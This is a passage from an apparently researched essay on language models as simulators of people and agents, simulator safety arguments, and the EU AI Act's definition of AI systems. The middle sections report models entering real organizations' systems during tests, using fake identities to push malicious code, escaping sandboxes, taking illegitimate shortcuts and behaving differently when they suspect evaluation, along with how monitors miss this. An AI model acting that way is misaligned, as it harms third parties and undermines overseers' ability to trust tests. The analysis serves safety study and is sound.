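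Thorough checks can also be expensive. At the lowest OpenAI prices of June 2025, one run with 100 agents in their example would cost about $5. If the design involves ten choices with two options each, testing every combination 30 times would take 30,720 runs and cost about $150,000. Changing one choice at a time would cost less than $2,000 but would miss problems that arise only when choices interact.

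Chen (2026), in *Human-Simulation Interaction*, replies that accuracy is often the wrong goal. Policy problems rarely have a correct answer that anyone could check beforehand, so people who use a simulation to predict outcomes will never have good grounds to trust it. They should instead vary the conditions to explore possibilities they had not considered. Schelling's model was valuable in this way, though it predicted nothing about any particular city.

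Exploration requires less evidence than prediction, but older models like Schelling's still have an advantage over language models. Anyone can confirm that his rule leads to segregated boards, whether or not real people follow it. If a hundred simulated tenants riot after a rent increase, the researcher learns only that this model produced a riot with these prompts, and a different format might not have. Models that tend to give typical answers may also miss the unusual reactions that exploration is supposed to find. Chen acknowledges this tendency and warns that exploring can produce false confidence as easily as insight. Ye and colleagues would accept modest evidence for exploratory work, but they still want researchers to show that a result doesn't depend on a single prompt, random starting point or model.

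### Uses that the evidence supports

The best-supported use of language models as stand-ins is to decide what to test on people. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) describes a project with Colgate-Palmolive covering 57 surveys about personal-care products and 9,300 human responses. The simulated customers ranked the products by how likely people were to buy them, with about 90% of the reliability that people achieve when they answer twice. A company could use such a ranking to choose which products to show to real customers, whose responses would reveal any mistakes.

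Estimates of group averages can be useful too, if researchers first calibrate them with human data. Suppose a model predicts that 60% of people support a policy, but 52% of a random sample of real people do. The researchers can subtract eight points from the model's estimates for similar questions if they have reason to think the error is the same. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) considers this much sounder than treating simulated and human answers as interchangeable, which it calls unsuitable for confirming a hypothesis. It also warns that the savings may be modest when people's behavior varies a lot. *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) likewise recommends calibrated averages but says they do not validate simulations of individuals.

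Researchers should also compare the model with a simpler method, because its accuracy alone can overstate how much it adds. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a specialized model correctly predicted which way groups differ in their opinions 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for an ordinary statistical model based on demographics. Newer models still need checking, since *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) found that samples made with GPT-5.4 still differed meaningfully from human ones.

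The evidence does not support using simulated people to predict what a particular person will do, to estimate the size of an effect without human data, or to choose a policy without further testing. Peng and colleagues found that digital twins were less accurate for people with lower incomes and less education, so a government that relied on simulated citizens to judge a cut in benefits might be most wrong about the people who need those benefits. Park and colleagues' fuller simulations reduced these gaps on survey questions, but did not predict people's choices in games for money any better than the average did.

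## Whether a system that only simulates an agent is safer

A riot among a hundred simulated tenants in a research study damages no real buildings. Some people who call language models simulators hope that something similar holds more widely, so that a system that only portrays agents would be safer than an agent with its own goals. People who worry about powerful agents point out that almost any goal gives a system reason to gather resources and avoid shutdown, since it can't achieve anything once it is switched off.

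### What prediction rewards

janus based this hope on how prediction training scores a network. Each next token comes from a real document, whatever the network predicted. The network's own output never becomes part of the text, so it has no consequences that training could reward.

Suppose that in a training text "the coffee is" continues with "hot" two-thirds of the time and "cold" one-third. After "cold", the next word is always the same. After "hot", it is equally likely to be any of ten words. The best predictor gives "hot" a probability of 2/3 and "cold" 1/3, for an average loss of 0.92 bits on that word. A network that gave "cold" a probability of 99% would have an average loss of 4.43 bits, and the words that follow would be no easier to predict, because they still come from the document.

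Suppose the training program let the network write the continuation itself and rewarded it for producing text that is easy to predict. The best strategy would be to write "cold" every time. The network would get its reward by changing the text, whereas ordinary prediction training rewards it only for correctly predicting text it can't change.

janus concluded that a network trained only on prediction has no incentive to make its future inputs easier, to improve itself or to resist shutdown. One would expect all three from an agent whose goal was to predict text well. Training doesn't favor the survival of the characters either. A villain's scheme may collapse simply because schemes in stories often do.

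The "orthogonality thesis", an older idea in AI safety, holds that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. janus adapted it into a "prediction orthogonality thesis", which holds that a model trained to predict can simulate agents with any goals and any degree of skill up to the limit of the model's own ability. Prediction training doesn't push the network toward dangerous characters, which is partly reassuring, but it doesn't rule them out, and a better predictor can simulate more capable ones.

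The argument also concerns what training rewards, which may differ from what it produces. A network that predicted text well as a means to another goal could have the same loss as a plain predictor, just as the fitted line and the cooling rule agree for the first three minutes. janus allowed for this by limiting the claim to networks that actually learn the prediction task.

### Choosing what to predict

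In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) asked how people could use a very powerful predictor safely. Their method is to choose the opening text so that its most likely continuation is useful. Someone who wants help with a research problem might supply the title page of a paper by a careful human expert. Hubinger and colleagues considered this the safest known way to get work from language models at or slightly above human level. One reason is that prediction is a simple objective, so they thought training was less likely to produce a system with some other goal.

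Many of the risks they list come from what the model might predict, such as the output of another AI. Suppose a model predicts that in some future year people will write 90% of papers and AI systems 10%, but that an AI's paper is 50 times as likely to contain a real solution to a given problem. If the prompt says that the paper contains a solution, the probability that an AI wrote it rises to about 85%. An accurate prediction would then imitate that AI, including any harmful aims it had. This effect is stronger when someone asks for more impressive work, so the method is riskiest for the tasks where it would be most valuable.

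Marks and colleagues note that text about earlier chatbots already seems to influence the characters that current assistants portray. When they began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a remark about hiding a secret goal, the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips, the stock example of a misaligned goal in stories about AI takeover.

Another risk is that a prediction can affect what it predicts. If a trusted model predicts a 5% chance that a bank will fail this week, customers leave their money in and the bank survives. If it predicts a 90% chance, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Either forecast would look accurate afterward, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer the harmless one.

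### Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose removing the characters as well. Their "Scientist AI" would explain the world from observations rather than act in it to imitate or please people. One part would generate theories that account for the data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving a probability with each answer. If several theories fit the data, the answers should reflect their disagreement.

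Asked whether a drug is safe, a base language model predicts what somebody would write next, and that person might be mistaken or selling the drug. Scientist AI is supposed to estimate the probability that the drug is safe. According to Bengio and colleagues, agency requires intelligence, goals and some means of acting, and their design tries to keep the intelligence while limiting the other two. Like a traditional simulation, Scientist AI would have an explicit theory and work out what follows from it, but the computer would find the theory.

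Scientist AI has also been proposed as a way to supervise AI agents. Before an agent acted, Scientist AI would estimate the probability that the action would cause harm and block it if the estimate were above a set limit. The limit would have to be very low for an agent that acts often. If it were 1 in 10,000 and the agent took 50,000 actions a day with estimates just below that, about five harmful actions would get through each day on average, even if every estimate were correct.

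Such a system would also be fairly easy to turn into part of an agent. A short program could query it for the action most likely to bring about some result, carry out that action, feed back what happened and repeat. The question-answering system would still have no goal of its own, which is an advantage over an agent with hidden goals, but the combined system would pursue whatever goal the user had typed in.

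### Characters connected to tools

Developers already run language models in loops where the model writes a command, ordinary code executes it, and the model continues from text that now includes the result. Searle was right that a simulated storm leaves nobody wet, but simulated addition still gives a real sum, and breaking into a computer is more like addition. A command that a fictional hacker would type works as well as a real hacker's if something executes it. A portrayed agent is physically harmless only while nothing executes its words, and even then they may persuade a reader to do something.

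Later training weakens janus's argument too. In reinforcement learning, the model generates a whole attempt at a task and the training program scores the result, for example by checking whether code passes its tests. The parameters then change so that the steps in successful attempts become more likely. The model is thus rewarded for the consequences of its own output. If obtaining extra passwords helps the model finish tasks and the scoring doesn't penalize it, training can reinforce the habit without any developer intending it. janus was writing mainly about networks trained only to predict, and left open how far reinforcement learning would change them.

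Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behavior without any characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues give the example of networks that learned to play chess, shogi and Go better than any human, starting from random parameters and seeing no human games. An assistant's network, however, starts with extensive training in portraying agents. Marks and colleagues think further training will usually adapt this ability rather than build a second one from scratch, much as evolution adapted the same forelimb bones into wings and flippers.

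The evidence on how much post-training adds to a model's abilities is mixed. One study cited by Marks and colleagues found that models struggled to learn ciphers that were rare in their original training text, which suggests that post-training mostly brings out existing abilities. Another found that small models seemed to learn difficult chess puzzles from scratch. The more post-training adds, the more plausible Marks and colleagues find it that a model could have goals that belong to no character. Such goals might also arise if developers trained models on work that no person in the training text has ever done, such as running hundreds of factories directly from their sensors.

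### Where an assistant's goals could come from

Marks and colleagues describe a range of views about whether an assistant has goals beyond those of the character it portrays. They call one end the "operating system" view and the other the "shoggoth" view, after a shapeless monster from horror fiction that people online draw wearing a friendly mask.

| View | Where goals come from | What could surprise someone who fully understood the Assistant character |
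|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Only the characters | Errors in how the network portrays the character |
| Router | The characters, plus a simple mechanism that chooses among them | A change of character that serves a goal from training |
| Shoggoth | The network itself, which plays the Assistant for its own reasons | The network could drop the character altogether |

The operating system view resembles janus's comparison of the network to a law of physics. On this view, post-training may add something like a content filter, but no new goals.

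The router view is easy to overlook because the system can deceive people without any character lying. Suppose a network can portray Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops at 2020. Its developers train it to be knowledgeable but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to portray a version of Alice who lies, or to portray Alice most of the time and switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. Bob doesn't know the results, so someone who examined Alice and Bob for dishonesty in the second case would find none. A network trained to hold people's attention might similarly learn to switch characters until one held it, even if no character had that aim.

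The network could also portray a character who is playing the Assistant, or a story that ends badly. In the series *Breaking Bad*, a chemistry teacher gradually becomes a drug lord. An assistant in a story like that could be sincerely helpful at the start, and no test of its intentions at that point would detect how the story ends.

Developers could learn most of what they need to know from a safety test of the Assistant if the operating system view is right, but much less if the shoggoth view is. Some evidence counts against a strong version of the shoggoth view. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation formatting, it continued with the kind of technical data that might follow such a line in a programmer's file, as a base model would, instead of writing a poem. A network with strong goals of its own would presumably pursue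 them outside conversations too.

Their coin-flip experiment gives a different result. They wrote a user message that offered Claude Sonnet 4.5 two tasks and said a coin flip would decide between them. Heads meant calculating the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, a type of task the model tends to prefer. Tails meant writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply, one of the tasks it least prefers. The message broke off just before the user said how the coin had landed, and the model had to continue it. It gave "heads" a probability of 88% and "tails" 1%, with the rest going to other words.

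They repeated this with 50 versions of the message, combining five preferred tasks with five dispreferred ones and swapping which task went with heads. The swap controls for the possibility that people write "heads" more often. The trained model still strongly favored whichever outcome led to the preferred task, while the base version of the same model usually stayed near 50%.

A coin suits this test because the unbiased prediction is obvious. The model was also completing the user's words, not the Assistant's, so there was no obvious reason for its predictions to reflect the Assistant's preferences. Marks and colleagues take the result as evidence against the extreme view that a post-trained model is still purely a predictor, but they don't think it establishes where the preference comes from. The network itself might have acquired preferences like the Assistant's. It might have learned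 to predict stories in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Or the Assistant's traits might carry over into every character the network portrays, including the user, which is how the operating system view can explain the result.

A follow-up could separate some of these explanations by using a message in which the coin decides what happens to a stranger and the model has no task to do. If the model still predicted the pleasant outcome, a general tendency toward stories that go well would be a more likely explanation. If its prediction went back to 50%, the preference would seem to concern its own tasks.

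### Two meanings of "simulated"

"Simulation" has a second meaning in AI safety. So far, it has referred to a network portraying an agent. Testers also simulate the agent's surroundings, such as a company and its computers, so that a model can attempt an attack without hurting anyone. A simulated agent can act in real surroundings, as assistants with tools do every day.

Several incidents in 2026 show how much a system's safety depends on its surroundings. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on July 30, disclosed that Claude models gained unauthorized access to the systems of three organizations during tests. The company later found a fourth incident. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error connected them to the real internet.

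Anthropic first thought that the models had attacked real systems because they believed those systems were part of the exercise, but it revised this explanation in September. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, Anthropic writes that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed.

Its main evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious incident. Investigators showed fresh copies of the model the outputs it had received from other computers during the incident, one at a time. The copies judged 79% of them likely to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of the total. So the model could recognize the evidence, but usually explained it away or ignored it once absorbed in the task.

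The investigators also restarted the model from points partway through the incident with altered evidence. At one of these points, stronger signs that the internet was real raised the share of runs in which the model said it was real from about 11% to 88%. But the model kept acting outside the test environment at about the same rate, roughly 45%. It stopped using the same route only when told outright that the target was a live computer on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

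A reminder of which systems the task covered stopped the model 90% of the time if it came immediately before the next action, but only 40% of the time if it came three turns earlier. The investigators call this a momentum effect. One would expect roughly this from a simulator whose output has to fit the text so far, since a few more turns of hacking make further hacking a more natural continuation. But Anthropic doesn't attribute the effect to simulation, and reinforcement learning that rewards persistence could also produce it.

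The other two models Anthropic examined in depth behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise covered it. An internal research model spent a long time checking whether the internet was real, wrongly decided it was a full replica, and stopped when it discovered the mistake. Stopping may have been luck, because the model usually carried on when the investigators reran that part of the incident.

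Anthropic attributes the incidents to biased reasoning and recklessness. It found no goals beyond the assigned tasks and no attempts to hide anything. The incidents therefore offer little support for the shoggoth view, but they show that a system can cause harm without hidden goals. Even if the simulator view is entirely correct, the organizations whose systems the models entered were still harmed.

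This kind of behavior has also occurred without the configuration error. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) distinguishes these incidents from tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. In the institute's tests, Mythos 5 and an OpenAI model created fake identities and tried unsuccessfully to persuade real people to approve malicious code, according to CBS News' *AI models are behaving unexpectedly*. Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

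### When a model suspects a test

People who validate a weather simulation can take for granted that it gives the same forecast from the same starting state whether a meteorologist is testing it or relying on it. Recent language models, however, often generate text saying that they may be in a test, and this can affect their behavior.

Whether a system can behave differently under test does not depend on whether it is a simulation or a learned model. FourCastNet is a learned model, but the maps of winds and pressures it receives contain nothing that would identify a test. Handwritten programs can also behave differently under test. In 2015, American regulators announced that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognize emissions tests and reduce their pollution only then. But somebody at Volkswagen had chosen that behavior, and investigators could look for the rule in the software.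 Nobody wrote such a rule for a language model, and any it learned may be hard to find inside the network.

A made-up example shows how this weakens validation. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of cases when it suspects a test and in 10% when it doesn't. Suppose also that it suspects a test in 90% of tests but never in ordinary use. The tests will find misbehavior in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9% of cases, while users will encounter it in 10%. Running more tests of the same kind would only make the developer more confident in the wrong figure.

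The problem seems to be growing. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than any other recent Claude model that they were being tested. Anthropic says this makes it harder to predict how they will behave in the real world. The two are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

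A model doesn't write down all of its suspicions. Anthropic described Mythos 5's awareness of being tested as significant and "not always verbalized", so for Mythos 5.2 it also looked for signs in the network's internal activity. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) recounts that an investigator with tools for reading this activity reviewed transcripts of the company's behavioral tests, and a judge scored each one. In 43% of them, the judge connected awareness of a test with a specific choice the model made. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

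cheema's complaint is that these figures give neither the direction nor the size of the effect. A model that suspects a test might refuse something it would otherwise have done, or it might do something it would have refused because it thinks nobody can get hurt. Without knowing which is more common, outsiders can't tell whether the test results are too favorable or too harsh.

There is some evidence on both sides. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The same line hardly affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative. But Fable 5.2 also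 cheated on an ordinary coding task whose scoring had a loophole, though it had seemed unusually honest on most of peralice's other shortcut tests.

In the hacking incidents, by contrast, the models cited the idea that their surroundings were simulated as justification for actions that would plainly be wrong in the real world. Telling a model that nothing is real may therefore make it less careful, while telling it that its conduct is being examined may make it more careful, and neither condition is much like ordinary use.

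Even large improvements are hard to interpret. Anthropic tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off test environment. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping it. Mythos 5.2 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of the scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Most of that drop may well be real, since a change in training could easily produce it. But Mythos 5.2 also suspects more often that it is being tested, and the percentages alone don't show how much of the drop comes from each cause.

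Anthropic ran into a similar problem when it built a simulated copy of the most serious hacking incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The newer models took such actions only after saying that their environment was simulated. This time they were right, so the result doesn't show what they would do if they said the same thing on the real internet.

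Developers can't easily remove a model's awareness that it is being tested. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, Marius Hobbhahn of the safety lab Apollo Research describes an attempt to filter out training examples that mentioned being tested. Awareness still rose during the short training run that followed. Hobbhahn expects this by default in any model trained with modern reinforcement learning. That seems plausible, because a model that can work out how a task will be scored is more likely to score well.

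Alternatively, developers could accept that models will recognize tests and train them to behave the same way whether or not they think they are being tested. Anthropic already asks this of Claude in its written description of Claude's character. Developers could then check for it by running the same task with and without hints of a test, as peralice did, and publish the difference. If the difference is small across many kinds of task, ordinary test results become more believable, though artificial hints may not affect a model in the same way as suspicions it forms by itself.

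Developers can also monitor what models do in real use, which is the nearest equivalent to judging a hurricane model on live storms. This works only if the monitor doesn't rely on the model's own account. Anthropic tested whether its newer monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught such behavior. One that reviewed the models' written reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because it concluded from that reasoning that the environment was simulated. A record of which computers the model had contacted would have been better evidence.

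## Where European law draws the line

Developers can mostly choose how they test and monitor their models, except where a law sets requirements. Lawmakers then have to define which programs the law covers. The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on August 1, 2024, defines an "AI system" in Article 3(1), and most of the Act doesn't apply to programs outside that definition. The classification can matter a lot, because a company that breaks one of the Act's prohibitions can be fined up to 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the law blog Data Protection Report.

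The European Commission, the EU's executive, has published guidelines on the definition. They deal directly with physics simulations that contain learned parts, so they are a good example of turning the distinction into a rule.

### The seven elements

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) break Article 3(1) into seven elements. The table applies them to the program that uses a handwritten rule to simulate a cooling cup of coffee.

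| Element | Meaning | Does the cooling program meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based | Runs on hardware and software | Yes |
| Autonomy | Produces outputs with some independence from people | Yes |
| Adaptiveness | May go on learning in use, but doesn't have to | Not required |
| Objectives | Has goals, stated or implied | Yes, to estimate a temperature |
| Inference | "Infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Probably not |
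| Outputs | Predictions, content, recommendations or decisions | Yes, predictions |
| Influence | Outputs can affect physical or virtual surroundings | Yes, for example if it controls a hotplate |

Six of the seven elements exclude very little. For autonomy, the Commission thinks it is enough that a system generates an output nobody controlled by hand or specified exactly, even if a person typed in the inputs. Lawyers at Linklaters, writing in Conventus Law, point out that most programs run by themselves once someone has written them. A word processor, for example, doesn't need Microsoft to intervene while a person types.

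Objectives are also easy to find. They can be explicit, such as reducing a measure of error during training, or people can deduce them from the system's behavior. The Commission distinguishes them from the intended purpose, which is the use the provider has in mind. A learned weather model's objective might be to reduce forecast error, while its intended purpose is to warn ships.

Whether a system counts as AI therefore depends almost entirely on inference. Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory introduction, describes inference as the process of obtaining outputs, which even a pocket calculator carries out. It also describes inference as the capability to derive "models or algorithms, or both, from inputs or data", which mostly concerns how people build the system. A neural network meets this second description even if its parameters never change after training. The recital adds that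 inference goes beyond basic data processing "by enabling learning, reasoning or modelling", and that the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations".

Recital 12 also counts logic- and knowledge-based approaches as AI techniques, so the line does not simply separate handwritten rules from fitted ones. The Commission's example is an early expert system for medical diagnosis, which draws conclusions from knowledge that doctors supplied. Data Protection Report calls this an apparent contradiction, since people wrote those rules too. The Act also has a provision on data for high-risk AI systems that involve no trained model.

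Traditional physics simulations are therefore hard to classify. They derive results from knowledge that people encoded, and they are certainly a kind of modeling. Their exclusion rests almost entirely on the phrase about rules defined "solely" by humans, and that word fits poorly with a climate model whose parameters scientists have tuned to observations. The Commission does not discuss this problem and assumes that simulations without machine learning fall outside the definition.

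### The exclusion for physics simulations

The Commission first published its guidelines in February 2025 and issued the final text on July 29. Paragraphs 42 to 45 cover systems that can infer, but only "in a narrow manner".

Paragraph 42 excludes systems that speed up or approximate well-established optimization methods. These include learned models that stand in for a function or a parameter "while maintaining performance". The European Commission counts many years of use as one sign that a system belongs in this group.

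Paragraph 43 applies the idea to physics. It excludes systems that use machine learning to accelerate traditional simulations or to estimate parameters for established physics models. In the Commission's example, learned models approximate cloud microphysics (how droplets and ice crystals form and grow) or turbulence, so that forecasts take less computing. Paragraph 44 also excludes satellite networks that use machine learning to predict traffic and allocate bandwidth.

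The reason, given in paragraph 45, is that although such systems may adjust themselves automatically, the adjustments improve their computational performance and don't change their decision-making models "in an intelligent way".

The part about estimating parameters would apply to the learned model that helped the developers of the ICON-A climate model rule out bad parameter values. It would probably also apply if NeuralGCM's developers used their training method to tune handwritten cloud formulas, since the result would be parameters in an established kind of physics model.

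The exclusion is less firm than paragraph 43 suggests. That paragraph states that these systems "would fall outside" the definition, but paragraph 45 states only that they "may be excluded" if the conditions hold. The Commission also rules out any automatic list and wants people to assess each system individually. Above all, the guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. A developer could rely on paragraph 43 and have a court rule years later that the Act had covered the system from the start.

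### A cloud formula, a forecaster and a dam

Suppose a weather center's forecast takes 60 minutes to run, 20 of them for its cloud formula, and the center replaces that formula with a network that gives nearly the same numbers in one minute. The forecast is now ready after 41 minutes and is otherwise unchanged. This is almost exactly the Commission's example, so the center can fairly conclude that its forecast model hasn't become an AI system.

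The exclusion is harder to apply when the network changes the forecast. It seems to assume that performance stays the same, but the Commission doesn't specify the conditions under which to measure it. For example, Rasp and colleagues' cloud network saved computing time but failed at 4 degrees of warming. NeuralGCM is further from the Commission's example. Its network works alongside established equations, but it does much more than save computing time.

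The European weather center, ECMWF, runs a learned global model called AIFS every day alongside its physics-based system. AIFS is very probably an AI system under the Act, because machine learning produced it, its outputs are predictions, and it contains no established physics model to speed up. It differs from the Commission's example, which illustrates help for physics models, because AIFS produces the whole forecast itself. The example's wording is still close to a description of AIFS, a learned model that approximates atmospheric processes and makes forecasts faster.

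A network that imitates an entire simulation would be harder to classify. It plainly accelerates a traditional simulation, but none of the simulation's equations run when someone uses it. The guidelines don't settle whether that counts.

If a dam operator connects a forecasting program to gates that open automatically when it predicts too much water, the system's likely classification depends on which part is learned.

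| Forecast | Rule for opening the gates | AI system? |
|---|---|---|
| Physics simulation | Written by an engineer | Probably not |
| Physics simulation with a faster, learned cloud formula | Written by an engineer | Probably not, if the exclusion still applies |
| Learned end to end | Written by an engineer | Very probably |
| Physics simulation | Learned from past floods | Very probably |

A bad forecast could lead to flooding in the same town in all four cases. The second row is the most uncertain. Its network still only saves computing time, which favors the exclusion. But the system as a whole now makes decisions without a person, and a court might not want to assess the cloud network separately from the gates it helps open. Data Protection Report doubts that the exclusion would protect systems that combine an exempt technique with others, because such combinations would not be simple.

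If the dam's system is an AI system, it may also be high-risk, the category with the heaviest duties short of a ban. Arthur Cox, a law firm, lists critical infrastructure as one of the high-risk areas. The classification then depends largely on whether the system is a "safety component", a term that the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) redefined. The new definition excludes AI systems that people use only for non-safety purposes, such as efficiency or convenience, but includes those whose failure would endanger health and safety. A program that only schedules the dam's maintenance visits might therefore not be high-risk, but the gate controller would be.

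The company that builds the gate controller may then need information that only the forecast's developer has, even if the developer has few duties of its own. *Practical Guidelines on Ethical Machine Learning* (Schmidt, Fink and Benn-Maksimovic, 2026), written for ECMWF, therefore recommends that forecast developers document their models for companies further down the chain. It marks each recommendation as general or specific to AI. The recommendation to compare forecasts with real-world data and other forecasts is general, so it also applies to physics simulations. The recommendations to check that the training data cover the intended use and to test whether outputs are physically plausible are specific to AI. For the plausibility test, the guidelines cite Hakim and Masanam's experiments with artificial disturbances.

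### Objections to the exclusion

In February, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, published its objections to the guidelines in *AI system definition guidelines fail to provide clarity* (2025), but the final text still contains the sentences the group quoted.

One objection is that the guidelines contradict the Act. According to recital 12, the capacity to infer goes beyond basic data processing, but the Commission accepts that the excluded systems can infer and still says they do not go beyond basic data processing. ICCL adds that any one of learning, reasoning or modeling should be enough. This is a serious problem for the exclusion, because a court would give the Act more weight than non-binding guidelines.

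ICCL also thinks that how long people have used a method is irrelevant, and it objects to a similar test in paragraph 49. That paragraph excludes any system whose performance a basic statistical rule could match, even if the system technically uses machine learning. The Commission's example is a forecast that tomorrow's temperature will equal last week's average. Taken literally, the paragraph would also exempt a large neural network that did no better than the average, and improving the network would bring it under the law. The straight line fitted to four temperatures of a cooling cup would presumably be exempt too, although it is a learned model by any ordinary definition.

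The guidelines are unclear enough that lawyers and campaigners read them in opposite ways. Paragraph 42 mentions logistic regression, a simple method that turns several facts about a case into a probability. Data Protection Report takes this to mean that programs using the method could be exempt, which would matter a great deal to lenders and insurers. ICCL argues that the exemption covers only the use of regression to improve optimization, so a program that uses regression to judge who gets public benefits is still an AI system. ICCL's reading fits better with paragraph 45, which distinguishes changes to a decision-making model from gains in computing speed.

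Lawyers at Linklaters object that the exclusion of physics-based systems seems to depend on a subjective view of their purpose rather than on the technology. They also find it odd to exclude optimization, since many AI tools essentially solve optimization problems. Under the Commission's approach, a neural network that models clouds could be exempt if it speeds up an existing formula in an old forecast model, but not if developers designed a new model around it from the start.

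Part of the pressure for exclusions came from the consultation that preceded the guidelines. *Analysis of EU AI Office stakeholder consultations* (2025), by the Brussels think tank CEPS, reports a major concern that the definition would accidentally cover traditional software. Industry organizations and companies that provide or use AI systems made up 47.2% of the respondents, and ordinary citizens 5.74%. The people whom these systems affect therefore had little part in the discussion, though that doesn't make the concern wrong.

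### The case for the exclusion

Purpose is a more reasonable test than its critics suggest. If a network gives a forecaster the same numbers sooner, the people who rely on the forecast face no obvious new risk, and the center can still run the old formula to check the network. It would be strange if replacing one formula brought a million-line simulation under a new law. Much of the rest of the Act also depends on a system's intended use.

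However, this argument depends on the quality of the check. Rasp and colleagues' network would have passed a comparison in the present climate. The exclusion would be easier to defend if it required developers to show that the learned part maintains its performance in all the conditions where people will use the simulation.

A broader defense is that classifying a system as AI usually has few consequences. In paragraph 63, the European Commission states that the vast majority of AI systems will face no requirements under the Act. The Act's heavier rules apply to prohibited practices, high-risk uses and a few cases that require transparency, such as telling people they are talking to a machine. Linklaters calls the Act "inch wide; mile deep" and concludes that the vague definition may not matter much, because most technology sophisticated enough for the regulated uses will clearly be AI and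 the question is largely academic elsewhere. That seems right for AIFS as a source of ordinary forecasts.

Paragraph 63 slightly overstates the point. When the Commission wrote it, Article 4 of the Act required everyone who provides or deploys an AI system to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy". Since the 2026 amendment, they have only had to take measures that support AI literacy, not to guarantee any particular level. So an organization with a learned forecaster still has a small duty that it wouldn't have if it used only a physics simulation.

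The defense that most AI systems are harmless also fails where the definition matters most. If the dam's gate controller isn't an AI system, none of the high-risk rules apply to it, however many people live downstream.

Lawmakers amended the AI Act in 2026 but left its definition of an AI system unchanged. The Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27 according to the law firm Cooley, changed the Act's list of definitions only by rewording "safety component" and adding two entries on company size. It also postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems built into regulated products, according to the European Parliament's summary. The Commission designed its guidelines on the definition to evolve with experience, according to SCL's *European Commission publishes draft guidelines on AI system definition* (2025), so the exclusion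 could change before those dates.

### Scientific models and the general-purpose rules

A separate part of the Act covers general-purpose AI models, which companies can build into many different products. Such a model must show "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks competently. Because that is hard to measure, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a simpler indicator. A model probably counts if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

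Training computation is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training examples. By a common estimate, training a language model takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. A model with a billion parameters would therefore reach the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens.

One of the Commission's examples is a model trained specifically on weather patterns or physical systems with 10²⁴ operations, ten times the threshold. It is not a general-purpose model if it can't generate text, speech, images or video in the relevant way and does only a narrow set of tasks. A model that only transcribes speech is also excluded, even though it generates text and uses as much computation. Classification ultimately depends on how general the model is, and the threshold is only a quick way to estimate that.

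A weather model can therefore be an AI system without being a general-purpose model, and AIFS is probably an example. A large language model, by contrast, is still a general-purpose model even when a social scientist uses it only to imitate voters, because the category depends on what the model can do.

The European Commission singles out language because models can use it to "communicate, store knowledge, and reason". People who think language models only simulate knowledge would reject that description, but the legal result would be the same because the test concerns how many tasks a model performs competently.

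It is less clear how the Commission would classify a single scientific model that forecast weather, designed alloys and predicted protein shapes. The Commission allows for models that are exceptionally general despite missing the indicator, but it doesn't explain how different the tasks have to be. In its weather example, it treats "physical systems" as one narrow field.

### The OECD's broader definition

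The EU's definition closely follows one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, revised in November 2023 and explained in a memorandum the following March (OECD, 2024). Both definitions rely on the phrase about inferring how to generate outputs. The main difference in wording is that the OECD puts autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, as ways in which AI systems vary, whereas the EU includes them in its list of elements.

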